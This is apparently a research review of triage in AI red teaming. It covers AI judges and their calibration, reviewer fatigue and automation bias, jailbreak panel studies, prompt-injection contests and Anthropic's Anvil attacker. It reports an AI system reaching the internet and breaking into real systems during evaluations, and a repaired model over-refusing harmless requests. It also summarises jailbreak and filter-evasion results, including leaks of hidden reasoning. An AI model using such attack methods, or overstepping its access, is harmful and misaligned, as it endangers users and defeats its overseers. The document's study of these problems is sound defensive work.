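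Suppose the shop tolerates 10 percent disagreement, and 200 labelled items lie above the current threshold. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of them, the observed rate is 6 percent and the upper bound at 90 percent confidence is about 9 percent, so the threshold can go lower. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is only 8 percent, but the bound is about 11 percent, so the search stops and returns to the previous threshold. Using the bound guards against a sample that understates disagreement by chance. At this confidence level, the true disagreement rate above the chosen threshold will exceed 10 percent in at most about one calibration in ten.

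The guarantee works with almost any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more cases for people to review. Models tended to overstate their confidence when asked for it directly. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model several sets of example preferences, each representing a different annotator, and measured how much the resulting predictions agreed.

In a test on a collection of summaries, a three-model cascade had a target of 90 percent agreement with human judgments. It decided 56 percent of the comparisons and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's answer whenever it reported at least 90 percent confidence decided 90 percent of the comparisons but met the target in only 42 percent of trials. In a separate test on chatbot answers, people agreed less with each other on the cases the cascade left undecided, so escalated cases may need two reviewers.

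*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a step before the case reaches a person. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, with a second threshold for the new verdict. The experiments covered factual questions and did not include the human review. For the shop, a search might settle whether a herb interacts with a blood-pressure tablet, but it would not settle whether "calming" is a medical claim.

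Such guarantees are a problem in adversarial testing because they cover overall agreement, which is easy to achieve when failures are rare. The judge in the worked example is right on 98 percent of replies, so it would meet a 95 percent target without escalating anything, despite its 1,990 false alarms and 50 misses. The shop would have to calibrate flagged and passed replies separately.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled items and the new ones come from the same distribution. An attacker model that learns during a run changes that distribution, and so does a new target, language or product category. If the shop calibrates on plain questions about supplements and the attacker then moves to role-play, the judge may be just as confident but wrong far more often, and the old labels would not show the increase in errors.

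The guarantee can still hold after a shift. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one set of chatbots and tested on answers from others, they still met the target more than 90 percent of the time, with slightly fewer cases decided. But those chatbots were not trying to fool the judge. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) reports recent work showing that such guarantees can fail after a shift unless somebody verifies them again. The shop should therefore label a fresh sample whenever the attack or target system changes, and regularly during a long run.

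### Four votes out of five

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used a panel of AI judges for triage. He attacked Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with the open-source tool HackAgent, using a set of 7,826 harmful requests. A first scorer flagged 6,840 replies as possible successes. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged reply, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed. The panel confirmed 3,217, or 47 percent.

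The share of first-stage successes that survived varied widely around the average. When an attacker model repeatedly rewrote its prompts against Opus 4.8, only 15.5 percent of them survived, so the success rate without filtering would have been more than six times as high. In a tree-search attack on Fable 5.1, 93.8 percent survived. That campaign used a different first-stage scorer, which may explain part of the gap.

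The number of votes required also affected which model looked weakest. The table gives the share of attempts counted as jailbreaks in the two kinds of attack that all three models faced.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 changed places depending on the rule. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20 percent of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four rated between 58 and 67 percent harmful. The four-vote rule therefore required all four other judges to agree that a reply was harmful whenever Gemini rejected it, which happened for 80 percent of the flagged replies. Franco kept every vote, so readers can see how a different rule would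 change the results.

The panel saw only what the first scorer had flagged, so it could remove false positives but could not recover misses. No large human audit has checked the confirmed jailbreaks. Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts and found that about a fifth of the replies opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing. Most of these still went on to supply the harmful content. One declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". If a review screen showed only the first lines of each reply, people would reject real findings, so reviewers need to use the three minutes to read the whole reply.

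### When people cannot keep up

In Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software, models produce findings faster than people can process them. The search looks for bugs in code rather than failures in AI systems, but the findings go through similar steps. Outside security firms reproduce each candidate, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals.

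| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the firms' check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. This is faster, but it leaves some of the sorting to maintainers, who also have to write the fixes. Anthropic's disclosure policy says it tries to agree with a project on a manageable pace before sending it many reports, and includes a proposed fix where it has one.

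The firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, compared with 18 percent in the shop's example. A reviewer can often run the code and watch it crash, but checking a medical claim requires a judgment about words. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high or critical severity, so the 94 percent may not hold for findings not yet reviewed.

People lowered Claude's severity ratings more often than they rejected its findings. By May, they had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and confirmed more than 90 percent as real, as Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. But only 1,094, or 62 percent, kept a high or critical rating, according to The Hacker News (2026). A team that orders its queue by an automated judge's severity scores should therefore expect many demotions. It should also check some findings from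 the bottom of the list, because reviewing only the top would miss dangerous ones the judge underrated.

Merging duplicates also went wrong at this scale. The number of reported findings fell in November, mainly because many had turned out to duplicate Anthropic's other findings (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Maintainers had therefore received several reports of the same bug. The shop can avoid this by merging findings before routing them, and again after a reviewer has identified the cause.

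The backlog is also a reason to slow the search. Once reviewers have a year's work waiting, another 10,000 candidates add little unless they help identify the most serious ones. The shop could use the same computing budget to reproduce and group the findings it already has.

### Searching old logs

Triage can also fail because some records never enter the queue. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems. The search began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The company relied on AI agents to search the transcripts this quickly.

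The search missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and a scan of it revealed the fourth incident. The account suggests that these transcripts were never among the 141,006. If so, neither a perfect judge nor a random sample of the runs the search had cleared would have caught the incident.

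Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which at three minutes each would have taken a person 460,000 hours, or roughly 230 years of full-time work.

The second search found all four known incidents and no others at least as severe. Checking whether a search finds known cases is a sensible test, but four cases are too few to establish high recall. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all of them would be compatible with a search that finds only 47 percent of such incidents. The test was probably easier than one using a random sample, since Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

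A stronger test would hide several dozen invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. People could also read a random sample of what the first scan discarded. Neither check would reveal records missing from the search, so somebody has to compare the list of records searched with an independent list of runs, such as the computing bills. The shop might only need to check that the number of conversations in the triage system matches the number its model provider charged for.

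## How reviewers tire and defer to the machine

The shop's triage plan assumes that a reviewer who opens a conversation containing a real failure will recognise it. People often don't, and "fatigue", the usual explanation, covers four different effects: attention drops during a long session, people miss rare things, they accept what a machine suggests, and disturbing material upsets them. A break may restore attention, but it does not make failures more common, and a rested reviewer can still trust the judge too much.

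### Attention over a long session

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours. The hand usually moved one step at a time but occasionally jumped two. The volunteers missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists still disagree about whether vigilance declines because watching is tiring or because monotony lets the mind wander.

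The result applies to some red-team jobs more than others. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in vigilance experiments vanishes quickly, whereas the image in screening work stays until the examiner moves on. A person watching a live agent test overnight is in the same position as Mackworth's volunteers. A reviewer reading a saved conversation about supplements can reread it, so a lapse of attention should do less harm.

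Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar decline in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, a coding agent, asked their permission before running commands, and partway through each session the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17 percent of these commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

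The cause of the drop is unclear. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They had also just seen 50 harmless requests, which gave them reason to expect another harmless one.

### Missing what is rare

People miss more when they expect to find nothing, even if they are alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in artificial baggage images. As the share of images with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Other researchers have since found the effect with letters, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms. It also affects trained radiologists and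 airport screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were no worse at telling them from other items, but were much less willing to report one. The true shift may be smaller than the published one, because the largest effects came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. Searchers also give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects in baggage images when threats are rare.

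A person reading chatbot replies could make both mistakes, by flagging only more blatant violations and by stopping before the harmful part. A reader who stops early could easily miss the jailbroken replies Franco found that open with a refusal.

However, reviewers also sort borderline replies into categories, and there they can make the opposite error. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which participants widened a category when it became rare and they got no feedback on their answers. With feedback after each item, they narrowed it. A pharmacist who rarely sees a dangerous claim and gets no feedback may therefore start flagging "calming", while one who is told after every reply that it was harmless may start to pass real medical claims. These experiments did not use chatbot replies, so it is an open question which error is more common in red-team review.

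The risk also depends on whether the reviewer is reading flagged or passed replies. In the shop's run, 18 percent of the flagged replies are real failures, well above the 2 to 5 percent used in most of the low-prevalence experiments. Only about one in 2,000 of the passed replies is a failure, so the rarity effect should be strongest when someone samples passed replies to find out what the judge misses.

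Estimates from a sample are less reliable when reviewers miss failures. Finding no failures in 1,000 replies that the judge passed was compatible with up to about 290 missed failures in the whole run, assuming the reader caught every failure in the sample. If the reader recognises only 70 percent of failures, the limit rises to about 420, and the judge's recall could be as low as 52 percent instead of 61 percent.

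### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong verdict, or to overlook a failure because the machine did not flag it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and traces both errors to attention. People check a system less when it seems reliable, especially when they have other work to do. Both experts and novices made these errors, and neither training nor instructions prevented them. The students who tested Park and colleagues' shopping assistant mostly kept the Detector's categories and drafts, possibly because of the same bias.

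How often the machine has been right probably affects which error is more common. Reviewers are likely to get used to dismissing the judge's flags when 82 percent of them are false alarms, and to confirming them when nearly all are real.

Routine approval is easiest to observe in coding. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and called the problem "approval fatigue". A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and do so more often as they gain experience.

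A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 percent of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person will approve 97 percent of them. The planted commands are better evidence because the testers should have rejected all 1,053. They caught 143, or 13.6 percent. A classifier that Anthropic was preparing to use in place of permission requests would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

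Anthropic had a reason to welcome this result, since it was making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a bad command could not hurt their own projects. A red-team reviewer would probably do much better than 13.6 percent, because finding failures is the reviewer's main task, while approving commands interrupts a programmer's. The closest equivalent in red teaming is a tester who approves one generated prompt after another.

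People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that the shop's reviewers will think more carefully when approving a set of attack strategies than when approving 500 prompts. Some of the rejected plans were surely a matter of taste, though, so the 39 percent figure doesn't show that people notice dangerous plans.

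Adding a person to a machine also doesn't guarantee a better decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Adding AI helped when the person was better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The experiments predate today's models, but scoring and triage are decisions, so having a person check every verdict of a more accurate automated judge may make the results worse.

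The rule for combining human and classifier verdicts matters a great deal. In Anthropic's experiment, people and the classifier both objected to 137 commands. Blocking every command that either objected to would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. If people could have overruled the classifier and had decided as the testers did, they would have undone 800 of its correct blocks. Most of the shop's flags are false, so it has to let reviewers dismiss them, but it could require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a flag about stopping medication.

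### What disturbing material does to people

Distress is a harm in itself, even when it doesn't affect accuracy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (December 2024) found little empirical research on how red teaming affects people psychologically. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming differs from content moderation because testers play a malicious person and help produce harmful material as well as look at it. They base this on comparisons with actors, therapists, war photographers and moderators, and on earlier interviews in which red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. They collected no new data from red-teamers, and interviews cannot show how common these reactions are.

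In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had studied at regional universities in South Korea, which many South Koreans look down on. They took measurements before and after a 45-minute session in which the participants tried to make chatbots express prejudice against people like them. The participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful.

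Participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply, each by an average of about one standard deviation of the changes. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought somewhat less well of their group, but individual self-esteem did not change measurably. Five of the 20 had reactions, such as a pounding heart or shame, that led the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and in interviews participants described a sense of purpose in protecting others.

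The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from doing a hard, frustrating task. Negative feelings rose more among participants who found the task more frustrating. The researchers took the second measurement straight after the session, so it provides little evidence about lasting harm. They also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and an unscreened group might have reacted more strongly.

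The result shows a drawback of having members of the targeted group score the dialogues, as STAR did, because they have to read insults aimed at them.

Evidence about longer exposure comes from content moderators. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America. On questionnaires, 26 percent scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder and 49 percent scored above the cutoff for depression.

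Clinical interviews with the American group indicated less current illness than the questionnaires had. Five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire cutoff for post-traumatic stress, but only one met the criteria for a diagnosis in an interview. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the other workers. A history of major depression was also more common among the moderators, at 58 percent against 27 percent, though it may have begun before they took the job. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed in depression. The sample is small, and these results don't prove that moderation caused the illness.

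Moderators also see photographs and videos of real abuse, so the figures are more relevant to testing an image generator than to testing the shop's assistant. None of these studies measured whether upset reviewers miss more failures.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Most of the remedies come from other fields. Where red teams already use one, researchers have rarely compared results with and without it.

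| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Best evidence | Evidence from AI red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted failures | Rarity | Letter searches, baggage screening | None directly; a coding study is closest |
| Judging before seeing the verdict | Automation bias | Follows from the mechanism | In use, without a comparison |
| Second reader | Missed failures generally | Mixed results in visual search | In use for disagreements |
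| Rotation and time limits | Vigilance, distress | Surveys of moderators | Recommendations only |
| Blurring or muting | Distress | Moderators' own accounts | Proposals only |
| Screening, breaks and debriefing | Distress | Practice in theatre and journalism | In use, without a comparison |

Of the remedies for the rarity effect, planted failures have the best experimental support. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T on 10 percent of the screens. Adding 50 screens with feedback, either half or all of which contained a T, helped students find a larger share of the Ts on the other screens, and false alarms stayed near 2 percent or below. In a second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, and planting only Ts did not make them better at finding Os.

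This is consistent with the finding that feedback makes people miss more, though the two seem to conflict. Further work by Becker and colleagues suggests that planted targets help because they make targets seem more common. Constant confirmation that nothing is there has the opposite effect. Reviewers should therefore be told about the planted failures they missed, but not sent a message after every harmless reply.

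The gain may be modest in practice. Airports in many countries already insert fake weapons into images of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two readers.

Planting known failures in the flagged queue is still the most direct way to measure a reviewer's recall. If the testing team plants 100 and a reviewer finds 80, the reviewer's recall is about 80 percent, give or take 8 points. The planted failures should cover every kind of harm the team cares about, since practice on dangerous advice about pills may not help a reviewer spot an invented drug interaction.

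It should plant failures among the passed replies too. Planting 50 in a sample of 1,000 would raise the failure rate from about one in 2,000 to one in 20. Reviewers would probably find more of the real failures, but the measured recall would apply only while the planted items stayed in. When the subject is disturbing, each planted item also adds to the disturbing material reviewers have to read.

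Judging a reply before seeing the automated judge's verdict takes reviewers little extra effort. Timm and colleagues' reviewers and Alotaibi and Ahmed's labeller worked this way, but neither study tested whether it changed the labels. Hiding the verdict is not enough when the queue contains only flagged replies, because the reviewer knows the judge flagged every one. The testing team would have to mix in some passed replies, which would also give it the sample it needs to estimate how many bad replies the judge misses.

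Second readers have a mixed record. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which two searchers reduced the rarity effect and another in which they did not. If two readers each miss 30 percent of failures independently, both will miss only 9 percent of them, but that share will be higher if both readers expect to find nothing. A second reading of the whole flagged queue would take another 122 hours, so the shop should probably save it for the most serious harms.

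Forcing people to slow down is less promising. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve searches for rare targets, including a delay before answering, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also raised false alarms. Showing searchers which parts of the screen they had not looked at did not help either. A review tool that makes people wait ten seconds or scroll to the end relies on much the same idea. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that bonuses for finding rare targets help somewhat, but that rarity has the stronger effect.

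**Rotation and time limits** are reasonable precautions, but there is no good evidence for any particular limit. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between moderators' symptoms and their daily hours on distressing content. But most spent about four hours or less, probably because employers capped the time, so this doesn't show that longer shifts are safe. Kim and colleagues' participants became distressed within 45 minutes, which suggests that short sessions alone won't prevent distress. Moderators who thought their workplace culture was poor tended to be more depressed, though depression may also make a workplace seem worse.

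Blurring suits images better than text, because the words that upset a reader are often the ones that decide the case. Some moderators make pictures smaller or turn off the sound. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) suggest redrawing realistic images in an artistic style, but they did not test whether reviewers would still recognise a violation. For text, the shop could instead label conversations by topic, so that a reviewer can decline those about self-harm. It could also hide the severity score until the reviewer has judged the reply.

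Pendse and colleagues suggest following sessions with paid peer support and with set routines like those actors use to step out of a role and talk about playing it. Moderators who talked to colleagues had lower distress. Those who used professional services did not, but they may have sought help because they were already doing badly. Kim and colleagues screened applicants and offered a breathing exercise and a debriefing, but everyone received the same help, so its effect is unknown.

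*Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that crowdworkers are less likely than employed moderators to have a personnel department or mental health services. If the shop pays people by the task to read its worst conversations, it will have to arrange and pay for that support itself.

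## Which failures machines miss and which people miss

A tired reviewer can overlook a failure that the pipeline has found, but other failures never reach a reviewer because the search would not produce them. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that her husband has just died and asks for a large quantity of painkillers, and the assistant offers her a bulk discount. The reply contains no medical claim, so an attacker model searching for medical claims is unlikely to write her message, and a judge checking for them is unlikely to flag the reply.

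This is a missed failure type, a kind of failure that a method won't find at any realistic budget. Failures that a method finds slowly are a different problem, because the shop can pay for more attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 gets the assistant to tell a customer to stop taking her tablets, 30,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance of finding that failure at least once. But searching for more medical claims won't find the failure involving the bereaved customer.

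A count of zero does not show why a search found no failures. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described filters for a language model that had been through more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. No attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model gives. Perhaps no such attack existed, or the testers needed far more time, or they all searched in the wrong place. To tell these apart, a developer has to look for reasons the search might have been unable to succeed, such as an objective that excludes the failure, a language the attacker never writes in or a judge with no criterion for the failure.

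A higher attack success rate does not show wider coverage either. An attacker model might make 1,000 attempts on the shop's assistant and succeed 300 times, with 290 supplement claims and 10 invented battery lives. Ten employees might make 100 attempts in total and succeed 12 times, with six supplement claims, three invented battery lives, two leaked addresses and the bulk discount. The model's success rate is 30 percent, compared with 12 percent for the employees, but the employees found four types of failure and the model found two. Training the attacker on success alone tends to widen this gap. A fair comparison of coverage needs the same list of failure types for both sides and similar numbers of attempts, since making more attempts tends to turn up more types.

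### Two contests that people won

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that people who attacked defended models over several turns of conversation succeeded on more than 70 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences were in the single digits. The team released 537 of the human jailbreaks, which contain 2,912 messages, an average of 5.4 each.

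The attacker and the number of turns changed together, so the result cannot show which mattered. A person limited to one message might have failed too, and a model allowed six might have succeeded. Song and colleagues' scripted multi-turn attacks often succeeded, which suggests that the extra turns explain a good part of the gap, but their targets were ordinary models without these defences.

Automated attacks had a better chance in the next contest, in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. They got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, and checked every attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited the scoring.

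They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attempted prompt injections against an AI agent, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, and software told them whether they had succeeded. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the best-suited automated method, a search in which a language model keeps revising earlier attempts, succeeded 69 percent of the time.

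"Collectively" here means that a challenge counted as beaten if anyone beat it. If each of 500 people had only a 1 percent chance of beating a challenge, at least one would succeed more than 99 percent of the time. The result therefore shows what a large, motivated crowd can do, but it is weak evidence about a typical tester. It is still relevant to a developer, because a released product also faces a crowd, and one success may be enough to cause harm.

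The search also missed some attacks because it lacked information about the defence. Against a defence called MELON, it succeeded 76 percent of the time without a description of how the defence worked and 95 percent once the researchers provided one. A person can supply that description in a few pages. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of the defences as well.

The competition could not show whether people find more *kinds* of failure. Every challenge specified the malicious action the agent had to take, and each success earned 5,000 points minus the length of the winning text. This scoring rewarded people for shortening an attack that already worked and gave them no incentive to report other failures they came across.

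### Anvil and the bug bounties

Anthropic had long run a bug bounty, paying outsiders to find ways past its safeguards. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of developing an internal method that would match or exceed all the bounty's participants combined at getting past its filters for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the test would be whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. The company declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early.

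The system, Anvil, runs many independent copies of Claude in parallel. Each copy converses with the protected model and adapts its approach to the replies. In *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidongxi) reported test results in three areas.

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: 8 questions, 3 generations of filters | Best bounty submissions served as the baseline | More severe jailbreaks in 23 of 24 settings, equal in 1 |
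| Cybersecurity: 6 tasks, 4 model endpoints | Reported success in 11 of the 22 settings they tried | Success in all 24 |
| Leaks of a model's hidden reasoning | First substantive leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantive leak after 435 requests |

In the biological tests, Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours to draw out significantly harmful information. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes that the bounties used for comparison had stayed open for weeks or months. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil's attacks were also more severe on average for the same number of requests, so its advantage did not come only from sending more requests.

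People had chosen the eight questions and written the scoring, and they could give Anvil some strategies to start from. Unlike Anthropic's previous automated system, Anvil also had tools for probing the filters' scores. On a set of 124 cybersecurity tasks, Anvil completed 118 and the older system completed 75 with a similar budget. Some of Anvil's lead over the bounty participants may also have come from better information, if the participants could see only whether a request had been blocked.

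In the cybersecurity test, the scoring rule excluded nine of the 11 successes that human experts reported. Anthropic required the protected model to carry out every step of the attack itself, and in those nine cases the experts had used another model with weaker or no safeguards for part of the work. The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker has no reason to follow it. The nine excluded cases may therefore point to a type of failure that the contest could not count, in which a protected model contributes to harm that no single model would complete alone.

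The leak test mainly showed a difference in speed, since the experts also found the failure but needed more requests. Researchers scored each leak by how complete the revealed reasoning was and counted it as substantive above a set threshold. Anvil's first leak took 435 requests and the experts' took 102,200, a ratio of 235, but each figure comes from a single event. If each side had a constant, independent chance of success per request, the data would be compatible with Anvil being anywhere from about 6 to 9,000 times as efficient. Better evidence is that Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks within the number of requests the experts needed for their first leak. The worst leaks on each side were about equally severe.

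The human experts in this test seem to have automated part of their work too. They took more than 27 hours to reach their first leak. If they sent the 102,200 requests in that time, they averaged about one a second, which is too fast to do by hand. The test probably compared people using scripts with an AI agent that could decide for itself what to try next.

### More severe attacks from a narrower repertoire

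Anthropic also compared how people and Anvil attacked the biological filters. Claude described the methods in samples of both sides' attack records and grouped them into 54 strategies. Both sides used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. People used a wider range of strategies, even though Anvil produced more severe results in nearly every setting.

Anvil's results are more useful than people's to a developer who wants to know the worst that can happen today. Anvil scored higher than people on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and the strategies that only Anvil used had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for those that only people used. But a weak strategy can become important once the developer blocks the strong ones, or when a new model reacts to it differently. Anthropic's criterion for success did not require Anvil to find everything that people had found, so Anvil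 could meet it with 18 human strategies missing from its sample.

The counts are approximate because a strategy missing from a sample may appear in the full records, and Claude might divide up unfamiliar human methods differently from its own. The counts also cover only ways of attacking. All 54 strategies served the same eight questions, so neither side could have discovered a concern beyond those eight.

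Anvil's lead in severity is likely to grow, since it breaks through more often when a stronger Claude model runs it. The contest does not show whether its range of strategies also grows. A developer could test this by repeating the 54-strategy comparison with each new attacker model, using the same human records.

### Failures that no contest asked for

Everyone in these contests was told what to look for. A bounty participant who noticed that a model was cruel to a frightened user would have had no reason to report it, because the bounty paid for answers to eight questions about biology. The contests show that machines now beat most people at producing a failure specified in advance, but they did not test whether machines or people are better at noticing other failures.

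Microsoft's AI red team, which had built its own open-source tool for automating attacks, recommended automation as a way to test more widely in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). But it argued that people were still needed for their knowledge of specialised subjects, understanding of different cultures, and emotional intelligence. It reported that language models could recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content but were less reliable in fields such as medicine and cybersecurity.

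In one of the team's cases, testers checked an image generator for gender bias. They asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender, generated many images and looked at who appeared in which role. This kind of bias is a pattern across many images. A single picture of a male boss isn't a failure, so a judge that scores outputs one at a time will miss the bias however accurate it is. The shop's assistant could have the same fault if it recommended cheaper products to customers with certain names. Once somebody has thought of this, a machine can easily test for it by sending the same question under 1,000 names and comparing the prices of the products recommended.

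The other categories on Microsoft's list have changed to different degrees since then.

**Emotional situations** are now a subject of automated tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report from October, includes mental-health benchmarks in which simulated users behave adversarially. A model can play the distressed person, as with Petri's manic user, which spares human testers much of that work. But a simulated user resembles what models have learned about distress from text, and may explain its feelings more clearly than a real person would. To better test whether models can replace people here, clinicians and a model could design conversations separately, and other clinicians could then sort the failures without knowing who designed which conversations.

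**Cultural context** is harder to automate because the attacker model and the judge can lack the same knowledge. An attacker model can translate an insult into Korean, but Kim and colleagues' participants, who tested chatbots for prejudice against regional universities, knew from experience which remarks hurt. If the attacker model has no information about such a prejudice, it will not write prompts that test for it, and a judge from the same model family will probably not flag an insulting reply. Once people have supplied examples, the model can vary them.

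**Domain-specific consequences** are where the newest results most clearly weaken Microsoft's argument. Anvil outperformed people on biology questions, where Microsoft would have wanted experts. Experts are still needed to decide which questions are dangerous and whether an answer would help anyone do harm. Judges also tend to disagree with each other most in fields such as finance, where the rules are unsettled.

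Depending on a few experts has its own weaknesses. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks for relying too heavily on "subjective and time-intensive evaluations from a small number of human experts". Much of the assessment rested on the model failing to show good strategic judgment or original ideas in red-teaming exercises. Such exercises are slow to repeat, and another group of experts might have rated the same answers differently. The critics also suspect that one of the automated assessments did not bring out the model's full ability. If so, that test would have understated the risk, and having the same few experts score its output could not have revealed this.

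Models miss some failures because their own safeguards stop them from looking. When Anthropic left the usual safeguards on the Claude model that runs Anvil, the safeguards blocked 97 percent of the red-teaming sessions, 85 percent of them at the first request. A developer can switch these off for its own staff, but an outside team usually can't. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, had an AI agent repair a small model whose safety training somebody had removed. To avoid triggering the agent's safeguards, they left biological and medical questions out of the test, so the results cover neither subject. The shop should check for this gap first, because its supplement test consists of medical questions, and if the attacker model refused to write them, the test would show no failures.

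Skye and Eam's experiment also shows that a search can satisfy a measure and still leave a problem. The agent could test its repairs without limit on 338 questions. On 337 new ones, the repaired model gave harmful help in 1 of 663 judgments, compared with 26 for the original release. But it refused harmless requests in 25 of 348 judgments, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set. They caught this because they had thought to measure refusals of harmless requests and to withhold some questions from the agent. Otherwise, a refusal to tell a customer the dose printed on the packet would not have been identified as a failure.

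### What people miss

People's main weakness as testers is that each tries only a few things. Students who tested Park and colleagues' shopping assistant unaided used two or three strategies each. AI suggestions increased the range of strategies more than the range of failures found.

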